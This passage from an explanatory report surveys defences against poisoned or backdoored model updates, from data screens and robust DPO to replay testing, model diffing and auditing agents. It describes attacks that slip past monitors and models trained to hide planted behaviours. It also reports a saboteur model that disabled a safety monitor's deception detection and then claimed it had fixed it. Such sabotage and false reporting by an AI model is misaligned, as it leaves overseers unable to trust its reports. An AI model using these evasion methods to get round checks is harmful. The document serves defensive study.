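There is little evidence on how much these limits help. Souly and colleagues, Hillel and colleagues, and Pathmanathan and colleagues all started with the poison already in the training set, so their results show what a given number of poisoned examples can do, but not how hard it would be to get that many past a cap.

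### Duplicates and coordination

Attackers who need many similar examples may copy and paste them. Software can find exact copies by comparing fingerprints. To find near-copies, it can split each text into overlapping runs of five words, then divide the number of runs that two texts share by the number of distinct runs in the two texts combined. If two prompts have 40 distinct runs each and share 30, they have 50 distinct runs combined, so their similarity is 30/50, or 60%. The company might keep only one example from any group of texts with similarity above 50%.

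An attacker can avoid this check by varying the wording of the attack prompts. Hillel and colleagues found that prompts with varied wording worked at least as well as a single template. A language model can produce hundreds of variations in minutes.

Coordination checks look for accounts that behave alike even when their words differ. The 300 suspicious ratings in the chatbot batch promoted the same investment fund. If about one rated conversation in 10,000 normally mentions that fund, a batch of 50,000 should contain about five mentions, so 300 would stand out.

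The same 300 ratings are harder to notice if the attacker spreads them over 100 weekly batches. Each batch would then contain about eight mentions instead of five, and a count of eight or more would occur by chance about one week in eight. But over the whole period, the company would count about 800 mentions where it expected 500, which is far too many to be chance. The check should therefore cover months of data as well as the latest batch, especially if old ratings stay in the training set.

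A burst of similar ratings may also be honest. If the fund collapses and makes the news, thousands of people will ask about it on the same day. The software can detect that the accounts are acting alike, but it usually cannot determine why.

### Spectral signatures, an outlier test

Outlier tests flag examples that differ statistically from the rest. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) describes a well-known one for image recognition, where an attacker might add a small pattern to pictures of one kind of object and label them as another. The network learns to rely on the pattern, which leaves a trace in its internal calculations.

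To apply the test, an engineer first trains a trial model on the suspect data. The model's last internal layer represents each example as a list of numbers, or vector. The engineer computes the average vector m and finds the direction v, a vector of length 1, along which the examples' vectors vary most. An example with vector h gets the score [(h − m) · v]², which is its squared distance from the average along v. The engineer removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again.

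Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose four examples are clean, one is poisoned, and the average vector is (3, 3).

| Example | Vector | Vector minus average | Score | Score if the poisoned vector were (4.5, 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | (1, 3) | (−2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Clean B | (3, 1) | (0, −2) | 2 | 2 |
| Clean C | (0, 4) | (−3, 1) | 2 | 8 |
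| Clean D | (4, 0) | (1, −3) | 2 | 8 |
| Poisoned | (7, 7) | (4, 4) | 32 | 0 |

The vectors vary most along the diagonal on which both numbers rise together, so v = (1, 1)/√2. The squared distances along this diagonal add up to 40, compared with 20 along the other diagonal, where one number rises as the other falls. Clean example A scores [(−2 + 0)/√2]² = 2. The poisoned example has the highest score, [(4 + 4)/√2]² = 32, so removing the highest-scoring example removes the poison.

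The last column shows how the test can fail. If the poisoned vector is only (4.5, 4.5), it still stands apart from the clean ones, but the average changes to (2.5, 2.5), and the clean examples vary more among themselves than the poison varies from them. The direction of greatest variation becomes the other diagonal. The poisoned example is exactly at the average along that diagonal, so it scores 0, and the engineer would remove clean examples C and D instead.

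This failure is more likely when only a small share of the data is poisoned. If a share p of the data is poisoned and the average poisoned vector lies a distance D from the average clean one, the poison adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance along the line between the two averages. Suppose the clean data hardly varies along that line and has a standard deviation of 1 in its most variable direction. Then the poison determines v only if D is greater than about 4.6 when 5% of the data is poisoned, or about 14 when 0.5% is.

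Pathmanathan and colleagues tried the test on preference data for language models. They poisoned 5% of the pairs, enough to install a working backdoor, but the test did not clearly separate poisoned examples from clean ones. They explain that the last layers of an image classifier amplify the trigger because it strongly predicts the label. A language model writes a long answer instead of choosing one label, and the same amplification did not appear.

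Two other outlier tests failed. One grouped examples by how they would change the model's weights, but almost all the poison ended up in groups with clean data. The other removed the 10% of examples that the model fitted worst, and it missed most of the poison. Removing those that the model fitted best caught about 60% of the carefully chosen swaps but did poorly against random ones, so a company would have to know which attack it faced before choosing that filter.

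The team ran these tests with 5% of the data poisoned, though its most efficient attack needed only 0.5%. The spectral test would probably do worse at 0.5%, for the reason given above. Outlier tests also flag legitimate but rare examples, such as questions in a minority language, so a company that deleted every outlier would make its model worse for users who ask such questions.

### Screening by a language model

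A language model can read each example and judge its content, which none of the other checks do. It could recognise the insecure line of code in *LLM Hypnosis*, or notice that a user had asked for a random choice between a fact and a falsehood and then rewarded the falsehood. It needs the whole conversation and the rating, because the answer alone may look harmless.

Some bad answers are written to sound responsible. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a training set in which a model gives risky advice in a confident, professional tone. In some examples, the user asks for a summary of a pasted passage, and the answer leaves out the passage's warnings. A screening model can catch the omission if it compares the summary with the original, but it may need specialist knowledge to recognise bad medical or financial advice.

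Predicting what a model will learn from a whole dataset is harder. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured whether each became more prone to 16 faults, such as deception and flattery. They then asked leading language models to predict the results from the data. Each forecaster's score was how often it gave a higher risk to a case where the fault appeared than to one where it did not. The leading models scored between 48% and 65%, while guessing would score 50%.

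A more structured method reached 80%. A language model read a sample of the data and wrote a report on any pattern that could corrupt a model. Another step scored how strongly the data pushed a model towards the fault in question and towards any fault. A simple formula combined these scores with how often the fault had appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model already showed it. On a test set where half the cases were harmful, the method classified 70% correctly. It could help reviewers choose which datasets to examine first, but it makes too many mistakes to clear an update without further checks.

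Chen and colleagues also used these scores to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. The scores helped find problematic examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had missed. Models trained on the remaining data usually chose fewer bad answers in multiple-choice tests, but in open-ended conversations they behaved little better than models trained on all the data.

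### Harmful data that looks clean

Data can change a model even when nothing in the text is objectionable. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After filtering out anything that was not a number, they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the lists. This training raised the rate at which GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal from about 12% to more than 60%. Number lists from a model that behaved badly could pass on that behaviour in the same way.

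The preference mostly failed to transfer when the two models had different origins, which suggests that the lists carried no hidden message that a careful reader could decode. Two copies of the same model start with the same weights, so training one to imitate the other's output, even on an unrelated task, also moves its weights towards the other's.

When a company trains new versions of a model on text written by older ones, the versions usually share an origin. Screening the text would not help in this case. The company can use the provenance record to exclude everything an older version wrote, including material that looks harmless, but only after someone finds a serious fault in that version.

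An attacker can also design data to get past a particular screen. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude write training data that would make a small research model misbehave. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its real training data, and Claude could practise against that monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by placing the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

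The contest deliberately favoured the attacker. Outsiders cannot normally run thousands of trials against a company's private monitor, and Anthropic describes the monitor as only one of several defences. Still, a company should not treat a clean result from such a screen as proof that the data are safe. It should also keep the screen's detailed results private, because an attacker who learns which examples passed can use this to improve the next ones.

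Fiction is also difficult to screen because a chatbot that helps novelists must learn to write villains. Removing every story in which a character lies would make the chatbot worse, so the company has to test after training what the model learned from the stories.

### Training that tolerates some poison

A company does not have to find every poisoned example if its training method limits the effect of those it misses. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoning had a stronger effect with more passes through the data and with a lower β, the constant in DPO that controls how far the model can move from its starting point. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Fewer passes, a higher β and some clean data at the end may therefore help, but none is guaranteed to work, and they also limit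 what the model learns from honest feedback.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) provides a guarantee for one kind of attack, in which the attacker can swap the preferred and rejected answers in up to K preference pairs. Its method, Trim-K, calculates how much damage each swap could do and removes the K pairs with the highest potential damage before training, without trying to identify which pairs the attacker swapped.

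This calculation is possible because the method assumes a simple model, in which a fixed function ψ turns each prompt and answer into a vector and the model scores the answer by a weighted sum of the vector's numbers. Swapping the labels in a pair then changes the gradient, the adjustment that training makes to the weights, by an amount that does not depend on the current weights. The size of that change is s = β‖ψ(x, preferred) − ψ(x, rejected)‖, which is the same whichever answer is labeled "preferred", so an attacker cannot hide a pair from the method by swapping its labels.

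Suppose there are N pairs, and δ is the highest value of s among those that remain after trimming. For any attack with at most K swaps, the gradient differs from that of ordinary training on the full clean data by at most

B + Kδ/(N − K).

The second term is the most that the surviving swaps can shift the gradient. B is the error the company introduces by removing pairs, most of which may be honest. If the gradient stays this close at every step, the final weights also stay close, within a distance that depends on the shape of the training problem.

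In an example with 1,000 pairs and K = 10, ten pairs have s = 1.5 and no other pair exceeds 0.5. Without trimming, swapping the worst ten could shift the average gradient by up to 10 × 1.5/1,000 = 0.015. With trimming, surviving swaps can shift it by at most 10 × 0.5/990, or about 0.005. If the removed pairs would have had the same effect on training as the rest, B is close to zero and trimming cuts the worst case by two thirds. But the general limit that Yang and colleagues prove for B is 0.02 in this example, which would bring the total to 0.025, more than the 0.015 without trimming. The company cannot calculate B exactly, because that would require the true labels.

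The guarantee also depends on assumptions that a real chatbot does not meet. It requires ψ to stay fixed, but ψ changes when a developer trains all of a large language model's weights. It also requires the weights to stay within a bounded region during training. Finally, it assumes the attacker can only swap labels on existing pairs, so it does not cover a user who writes new prompts, as in *LLM Hypnosis*. Yang and colleagues report preliminary experiments with small models outside the simple class, but leave a guarantee for such models to future work.

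In their main experiment, they swapped 30% of 160,000 pairs, which they describe as a severe stress test. When the attacker chose the pairs with the highest s, trimming reduced the measured gap between the resulting model and a cleanly trained one from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attacker steering the model towards a specific target, trimming combined with a penalty on large weight changes did only 9% better than the penalty alone. With much less poison, discarding honest pairs could do more harm than the trimming prevents. That might be true of the chatbot batch, where the 300 suspicious ratings are only 0.6% of the total.

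Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derive a minimum number of swaps needed to steer the same simple kind of model to a chosen target, so an attacker limited to fewer swaps cannot reach it. The minimum is higher when the clean data would pull the model more strongly away from the target. This fits the finding that honest ratings on unrelated subjects offer little protection, since they have almost no effect on the model's behavior on the attacker's subject. A company worried about investment advice could collect more trusted examples about investments, which should help more than the same number of general conversations.

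The company still has to choose a K high enough for the guarantee to hold but not so high that it throws away good data. Limiting the number of ratings per account gives a basis for the choice. If the limit is three, an attacker who controls 100 accounts can supply at most 300 poisoned ratings. The company then has to estimate how many fake accounts one attacker could run, and its fraud team may know more about that than its machine-learning engineers.

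## Testing the updated model before release

Data checks can miss harmful updates, so a company also has to test the updated model. It can run the current and updated versions side by side and look for differences, which is easier than finding everything that might be wrong with an unfamiliar model. All the evidence in this section comes from tests of AI models, but in most of the studies, researchers built the harmful models themselves.

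### Regression tests

A regression test runs a fixed set of cases on both the candidate and the live version, and checks whether the candidate does worse. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for customer-service agents that runs this test on every candidate. Software generates simulated customer cases from the company's latest written procedures, then freezes them so that every candidate is tested on the same ones. A second stage inspects the resulting conversations for failures. The company then compares the candidate with the live version in real use.

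Small changes are easier to detect when both versions answer the same questions. Suppose the current version gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and the candidate gets 870. If the two versions had answered different questions, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. When the questions are the same, the company can count the answers that changed. If 50 went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, a split this uneven would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

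A regression test covers only what somebody thought to include. The line Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt passed weeks of internal tests before a broader set revealed the 3% drop. A team that tries dozens of candidates on the same frozen cases will eventually pick one that does well by luck, so it should replace some of the cases from time to time.

### Replaying real conversations

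A company can widen its tests by replaying conversations that users had with an earlier version. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They removed identifying details from the conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had the candidate model write the next answer. Another model then graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

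The team checked whether replay had correctly predicted which categories of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. Among categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was right 84% of the time. OpenAI had chosen its existing test prompts because they had caused trouble before, and they covered only some of the categories. In those categories, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing prompts.

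Replay was less reliable at predicting exact rates. Some of the models used their web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The team attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product. Across all 20 categories, replay did no better than a forecast of no change, largely because many rates hardly moved. Replay is most useful for detecting large changes in behaviour, which are also the changes reviewers most need to know about.

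Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of the conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. It labelled replayed conversations as tests at a rate much closer to that for real ones.

Agents that edit files or send messages are harder to replay because an untested model could damage live systems. The team had another model imitate the tools' responses, guided by the original session and a copy of the code. A judge model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

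### Why ordinary tests miss a hidden trigger

Replaying sampled conversations can reveal only the failures they trigger. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, replaying one million gives about a 10% chance of triggering it at least once. A 95% chance would require replaying about 30 million.

A backdoor's trigger may never appear during testing. If the trigger could be any two words from a vocabulary of 20,000, there are 400 million possible pairs, and the right pair may work only in a particular kind of task.

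Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, counted an update as backdoored only if it followed a hidden rule in at least 95% of its answers to prompts with the trigger and at most 2% of its answers to other prompts. It also had to answer at least 95% of the other prompts correctly. Of 48 attempts to build such an update, 47 met this standard, and all 47 would have done well on an ordinary test set.

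### Comparing what the two versions write

A tester can also search for differences without choosing a behaviour to test in advance. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) does this for attacks in which the trigger is a whole task. For example, a poisoned model might promote a certain place whenever someone asks it for a short poem.

Their method first looks for the tasks on which the update changed the model most. It gives both versions the same text and compares the probabilities they assign to each possible next token. If the two sets of probabilities are p and q, and m is their average, the difference is

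½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m),

where KL(p‖m) is the sum of p × log₂(p/m) over all tokens. The result is 0 when the versions agree completely and 1 when they have no token in common. If the old version gives two tokens 90% and 10%, and the new one gives them 50% each, the difference is about 0.15. The method averages this over up to 30 prompts for each of 141 tasks and keeps the three tasks with the highest scores.

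Ordinary training also changes these probabilities, so a high score alone proves little. The method has both versions write about 90 answers to each shortlisted task and looks for words or phrases the old version never used. It flags the update if one of them appears in at least 60% of the new version's answers.

The researchers tested this on 108 poisoned versions of a model with 8 billion weights, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10 to 50 poisoned ones. The method identified the poisoned task in 56 of them. Many of the attacks had barely worked, and the method identified the poisoned task in 45 of the 53 that succeeded at least 60% of the time. It also flagged one of 30 clean models. Without the old version's answers for comparison, the search for repeated phrases flagged 28 of those 30 clean models.

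The list of tasks has to include the one the attacker chose. When Sun and colleagues removed that task from the list, the method passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. The method also did worse when the legitimate training covered more of the listed tasks. It correctly reported eight of 12 poisoned models with 20 such tasks, but at most two with 40 or 100, because the poisoned task usually dropped out of the top three. Keeping the top ten tasks instead brought the number back to eight but required 3.3 times as much text.

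A language model can instead read both versions' answers and describe any differences it finds. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that this worked for a model trained to give harmful advice. For a model trained to assume that the user was a woman, the method found shorter answers and occasional glitches, which were real side effects of the training, but missed the assumption itself. Comparing the models' internal calculations missed it too. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests, as a hypothetical, that an internal comparison could have caught the flattery in the April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

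### An AI agent that audits the update

The training data may contain the trigger, so a tester who has the data can search it. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an agent that can look for a trigger in the data and then try it on the model. They studied services that let customers fine-tune a company's model on their own data. The agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, receives the customer's data and the model from before and after fine-tuning.

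It has six tools and can use them in any order. It can read single training examples or get a summary of the whole dataset. It can put the same question to both models, and it can run Python code, for example to decode a cipher. It can also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either as written or altered, for example by adding a suspected trigger. At the end it gives the update a risk score from 0 to 10. Scores of 0 to 2 mean minimal risk, and 9 or 10 mean severe and systematic safety failures.

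The team tested the agent on eight attacks. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets. With all its tools, the agent caught every attack in at least some audits, but some attacks were much harder to catch than others.

| Attack | What the training teaches | How the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient persona | To obey any request under a certain system prompt | Identified the persona in the data and confirmed its effect |
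| False refusal | To talk about safety first, then comply | Identified the pattern and confirmed its effect |
| Letter cipher | To answer harmful requests written in code | Learned the cipher from examples and got harmful answers |
| Poetry cipher | To hide messages in the last words of lines | Detected it, but with more difficulty than the letter cipher |
| 1% poison | The obedient persona, from 10 examples among 990 ordinary ones | Needed the summary of the whole dataset to find it reliably |
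| Insecure code | To write unsafe code, which leads to wider misbehaviour | Detected it in some audits |
| Insecure code with a trigger | The same, but only after a trigger phrase | Gave it some of the highest average scores |
| Subliminal learning | Misbehaviour, through number lists from a misbehaving model | Had its lowest detection rate |

The agent caught the backdoor because the trigger was in the data. The number lists contained no such clue, and when the agent did flag that update, it often did so because it suspected the wrong kind of attack.

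The five benign updates trained models on general instructions, helpful answers, links between proteins and disease, Kashmiri text, and insecure code written for teaching. The team audited each of the 13 updates 20 times. With a threshold of 9, the agent flagged the update in 56.2% of the 160 audits of harmful updates and in 1% of the 100 audits of benign ones.

That 1% is a single audit, and the 100 audits cover only five distinct models. Repeated audits of one model show how consistent the agent is, but they are little evidence of how it would treat a different benign update. Even if the agent had flagged none of the five, the true share of benign updates it would flag could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. The team also chose the threshold using the same audits. Allowing no false positives would have reduced the detection rate from 56.2% to 6.2%. Removing the Python tool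 reduced the detection rate to 4.2% at the 1% limit, although the agent performed almost equally with and without the tool at a 5% limit. One or two high scores for benign models can cause swings of this size.

At the same 1% limit, the ordinary benchmark alone detected 19.4% of attacks and reading the data alone detected 23.1%. An agent that could read the data, question both models and run the altered benchmark detected 47.7%. In another setup, ten agents audited each update separately, and an eleventh reviewed their reports and investigated further. With only the data and the ability to question the models, this group detected 49.4% without a false positive, while a single agent with the same tools detected 5.6%. A single audit of this kind cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning itself.

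Some benign updates scored high for a reason. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, and the agent classified the disease data as false medical information. But the agent had no information about what each customer was trying to do, such as whether someone wanted insecure code for a security lesson.

### Judging a change against a brief

A model that starts sending data to a new web address may have a backdoor, or the company may have moved its servers and asked for the change. The test results would look the same in both cases. Bulut therefore gives the reviewer a brief of a few sentences stating what the update should change. The reviewer has to find any other change that affects security.

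The experiments used Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, trained to write code for web requests. When a prompt contained a secret phrase, the backdoored versions changed the ending of the web address from ".test" to ".invalid". The standard brief called for better code and prohibited any change to where requests go.

The reviewer, the language model GPT-6 Astra, read the brief, six example tasks and a one-page summary of the weight change, but never ran the updated model. To make the summary, a script compares the model's weights before and after the update and lists the tokens that the change affects most in two tables. The first table covers the main directions in which the weights moved. For the second, the script puts each of 115 tokens from the answers to the example tasks through the last processing block of both versions and subtracts one output from the other to get a vector d. Every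 token in the vocabulary has a vector e, and the dot product d · e measures how strongly the update pushes the model towards that token.

On one page, the row for "test" showed that the update raised "invalid" by 9 standard deviations more than the average token. None of the 22 clean updates that the script used for comparison had "invalid" among the top five tokens in that row. The page can show the trigger's effect without identifying the trigger.

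The reviewer flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored updates and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged seven of the 320 clean updates, a false positive rate of 2.2%. Because the clean updates were 320 separately trained models, this rate is much better supported than one based on five models. The true rate is probably below 4.1% for updates of this kind, though all the updates tested came from the same task generator.

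The reviewer flagged only one of the same 47 updates when the brief said that the company wanted addresses to end in ".invalid", but flagged 42 when the brief permitted a different ending. The reviewer was therefore comparing the change with the request, instead of flagging every change of address.

Bulut also tried a less demanding method that runs both versions on the six example tasks and their correct answers, without the trigger. A script lists the tokens that the update makes at least twice as likely, and the same reviewer reads the list.

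| Updates the reviewer flagged | Using the weight summary | Using the output comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, main weights retrained | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean, main weights retrained | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

An adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer trains while keeping the original weights fixed. The adapters in this experiment did not change the block that the summary's second table examines, so that table was empty. For the other updates, the difference between 46 and 40 could be due to chance.

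The output comparison can find a backdoor without using the trigger because it covers word probabilities as well as the text the model would write. Suppose the old version gives "invalid" a 0.01% chance at some point in an answer and the new version gives it 1%. Neither version would normally write the word, so an ordinary test would show no difference, even though the chance has risen a hundredfold. *Diff Mining* (2026) similarly reports that shifts in token scores can reveal what a model learned in fine-tuning, even on text unrelated to the behaviour.

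Both methods did well partly because the experiment suited them. Bulut designed the summary around this backdoor, and the example tasks were the kind it affected. Using the summary, the reviewer found 14 of 16 redirects to another new ending, but only six of 15 updates that added an extra web request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. It found only two of 16 harmful updates of kinds proposed by another AI model. The data were also heavily poisoned. At the lowest rate, 4%, the reviewer found 11 of 16 backdoors, whereas some of the attacks described earlier needed less than 1%. A simple script reading the same page flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, but it also flagged 26 clean ones.

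A brief needs to be specific to be useful, since one like "make the model more helpful" rules out almost nothing. Somebody other than the supplier should write it, because an attacker could otherwise list the backdoor as a requested feature. A brief is harder to write for a feedback-driven update, since nobody knows in advance how 50,000 ratings will change the model. It could state what must stay the same, for instance that the chatbot should not start recommending particular investments.

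### Finding behaviour that a model conceals

An auditor may have neither the training data nor an earlier version of the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's benchmark for this harder case, contains 56 models. Each was given one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained not to admit it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before the concealment training, models that had learned from documents about their behaviour confessed in about 51% of responses to test prompts. The stronger of two concealment methods reduced this to about 2%.

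An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the most useful extra tool. That tool had another model write many varied opening passages, which the model under test continued as plain text instead of as a chat assistant. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then gone through the stronger concealment training. The average success rate against these models was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

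Having a model write the user's side of a conversation may help reveal an unknown trigger. In one case, some models praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed them but treated other users normally, and the agent rarely noticed this by talking to them. When the agent used a tool that had the models write the user's side, the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another.

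The agent often failed to benefit from good evidence. In two thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-continuation tool, the agent never used it. In another case, it had a summary describing a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during conversations, but it mistook this for flattery. A tool that works well alone may add little to an audit, so a company should measure how often the whole audit reaches the right answer.

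These success rates are not comparable with the 56.2% from the fine-tuning audits. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results include no false positive rate, and an agent with ten guesses needed only one to be correct. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge during a model's normal development.

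### Anthropic's test with overt saboteurs

Anthropic has also tested a lighter version of the audit it uses before releasing its own models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work and prepared two benign versions. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur disabled the monitor's ability to detect deception and reported that it had fixed the problem.

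An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who did not know which of the five models were saboteurs then had two hours to examine the results. The researcher classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models.

The agent's report and average scores revealed only one saboteur. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations from the other two, but that evidence disappeared when it combined the results. If 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average rises only to 2.08. The researcher found the other saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores. An automated report should include its worst examples along with the averages.

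The test was easy in that nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and Treutlein and colleagues expect subtle sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to find. But it was harder than a real audit in another way, because the benign versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. The scores alone would have distinguished all three saboteurs from a released model. The test shows that the audit can catch an obvious saboteur, but with only five models and one researcher, it cannot establish a detection rate.

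### Matching the check to the update

Regression tests take so few resources that the company can run them on every update. Which further checks to run depends on what changed and what the company can inspect.

| Update | Most suitable further check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt or stored documents | Replay of recent conversations | Situations absent from those conversations |
| Public ratings | Replay, plus output comparison on subjects that stand out in the data | Rare triggers and subjects nobody thought to compare |
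| Fine-tuning data from a customer or contractor | Auditing agent with the data, both versions and a brief | Harmful data that contain no visible clue |
| New weights from a supplier, without the data | Output comparison against a brief | Tasks outside the examples |
| A major new version or new powers to act | Long automated audit, with a person reading the worst conversations | Models that hide their behaviour or recognise a test |

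Inspecting the weight change is best used as an addition to these checks. It reveals nothing about a new system prompt, which doesn't change the weights, and in Bulut's experiments running the model worked at least as well as inspecting the weights. The detection studies also did not test feedback-driven updates, because the researchers planted the harmful behaviour with example answers or documents and never with users' ratings.

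None of the checks has been thoroughly tested against an attacker who knows the method and can practise against it. Sun and colleagues ran a small test in which they varied the words that carried the attacker's message. This weakened all 12 attacks, and the method caught the two that still worked. But an earlier attack that rotated through five names for the same thing remained effective and escaped detection. Egler and colleagues failed to distract their agent with misleading data, though they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes a weight-inspection check for models whose refusals someone has removed. The check missed a model trained to evade it, and also failed when the supposedly clean reference model was itself compromised. Bulut did not test an attacker who could practise against the method, and Anthropic's saboteurs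 did not try to evade the audit.

As with data screens, keeping the tests secret makes it harder for attackers to practice against them, and so does changing some test prompts and thresholds for each release. A company should also take the old version of the model from its own records, since a supplier could provide a compromised one. These precautions offer little protection against an employee who can run the checks, because that person could keep retraining an update until it passes.

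## Deciding which updates go into the human queue

Once the checks have run, every update has an impact tier and a suspicion score. An update goes to a human reviewer if its tier is high or its score is very high. The company still has to choose how high a score counts as suspicious and the order in which reviewers take the updates. It may also have reviewer time left over. The costs in the examples below are invented, and most of the field evidence comes from software release, because comparable figures for model updates are scarce.

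### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the company will release an update unless a reviewer blocks it. Let p be the chance that the update is harmful and L the loss if a harmful update goes out. If a reviewer catches a harmful update with probability r, a review prevents an average loss of p·r·L. The review costs c in staff time. A reviewer may also block a harmless update by mistake, with probability f, and the company then loses the update's value V. A review is therefore worth its cost when

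p·r·L > c + (1 − p)·f·V.

Solving for p gives the lowest chance of harm that justifies a review, (c + fV)/(rL + fV).

Suppose a review takes half a day and costs $500, and reviewers catch 90% of harmful updates and wrongly block 2% of harmless ones. Real reviewers may do worse. An update to a medical chatbot could do $2 million of damage and is worth $100,000 if harmless, so a review is worth its cost when p, the probability that the update is harmful, is above 0.14%. For an update to an emoji model that could do $5,000 of damage and is worth $5,000 if harmless, the threshold is 13%.

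An attacker can lower the estimate of p by disguising the data, so it is safer to use the formula to order the queue and handle lower-tier updates than to use it to justify waiving approval of a high-tier update.

### Release, block or ask a person

The company can also block an update without human review. A classifier with a "reject option" can decline to classify a case and pass it on. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, describes the usual assumption that passing a case on carries a larger loss than a correct prediction and a smaller loss than a wrong one. The best policy under that assumption is Chow's rule, from 1970. Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1, a referral has a loss of k, and the update is poisoned with probability p. The expected loss is then p for releasing the update and 1 − p for blocking it. The company should release when p is below k, block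 when p is above 1 − k, and refer everything in between.

With k = 0.2, a person would see updates whose chance of harm is between 20% and 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule does not need exact probabilities. Once the chance of harm is known to be above 80%, it makes no difference whether it is 88% or 96%. A suspicion score therefore needs to be most accurate near the thresholds.

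This version of Chow's rule treats both kinds of error as equally costly and gives every referral the same fixed cost. With the costs above, the company should block an update outright when

(1 − p)·V < c + p·(1 − r)·L + (1 − p)·f·V.

The left side is the value the team gives up by blocking the update, and the right side is the cost of a review plus the losses from the reviewer's mistakes. For the medical chatbot, the threshold is about 33%. Above that, if a reviewer misses one harmful update in ten, the expected damage exceeds the update's value. After blocking an update, the team can still remove the suspect data and resubmit the update.

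A review also has no value if its result cannot change the decision. Suppose a reviewer objects to an update that had a 0.2% chance of being harmful. Since reviewers also object to 2% of harmless updates, the objection raises the chance of harm only to about 8%. For the emoji model, releasing the update would then risk about $410 on average, while blocking it would give up about $4,600. The company should release the update even if the reviewer objects, so it has no reason to request a review. For the medical chatbot, the company should block the update after the same objection, because the expected damage of $165,000 exceeds the $92,000 it would give up.

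Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove a general form of this. The value of consulting a person is how much better the best action would be after hearing their report than the action planned beforehand, averaged over everything they might report. They tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays with an image classifier and five radiologists. When correctly treating a patient and correctly leaving a healthy patient alone earned the same reward, readings that added more information also tended to be worth more. When correctly leaving a healthy patient alone earned five times the reward, 97.4% of the readings had no estimated value in the tenth of cases where radiologist and classifier disagreed most, because the decision would have stayed the same.

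Ranking cases by this value made better use of radiologists' limited time than ranking them by the classifier's uncertainty when many cases lay near the point where the decision changes. Otherwise, it did about as well as picking the cases closest to that point. A company that sends reviewers the updates with the most uncertain check results may likewise waste their time on updates it would release anyway.

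### A thousand updates a week

Suppose a company proposes 1,000 updates a week, of which five are harmful. The number five is an assumption, since nobody knows what share of model updates are harmful. The automated checks catch 56.2% of harmful updates and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, the rates Egler and colleagues reported for their auditing agent. The human reviewers can examine 40 updates a week.

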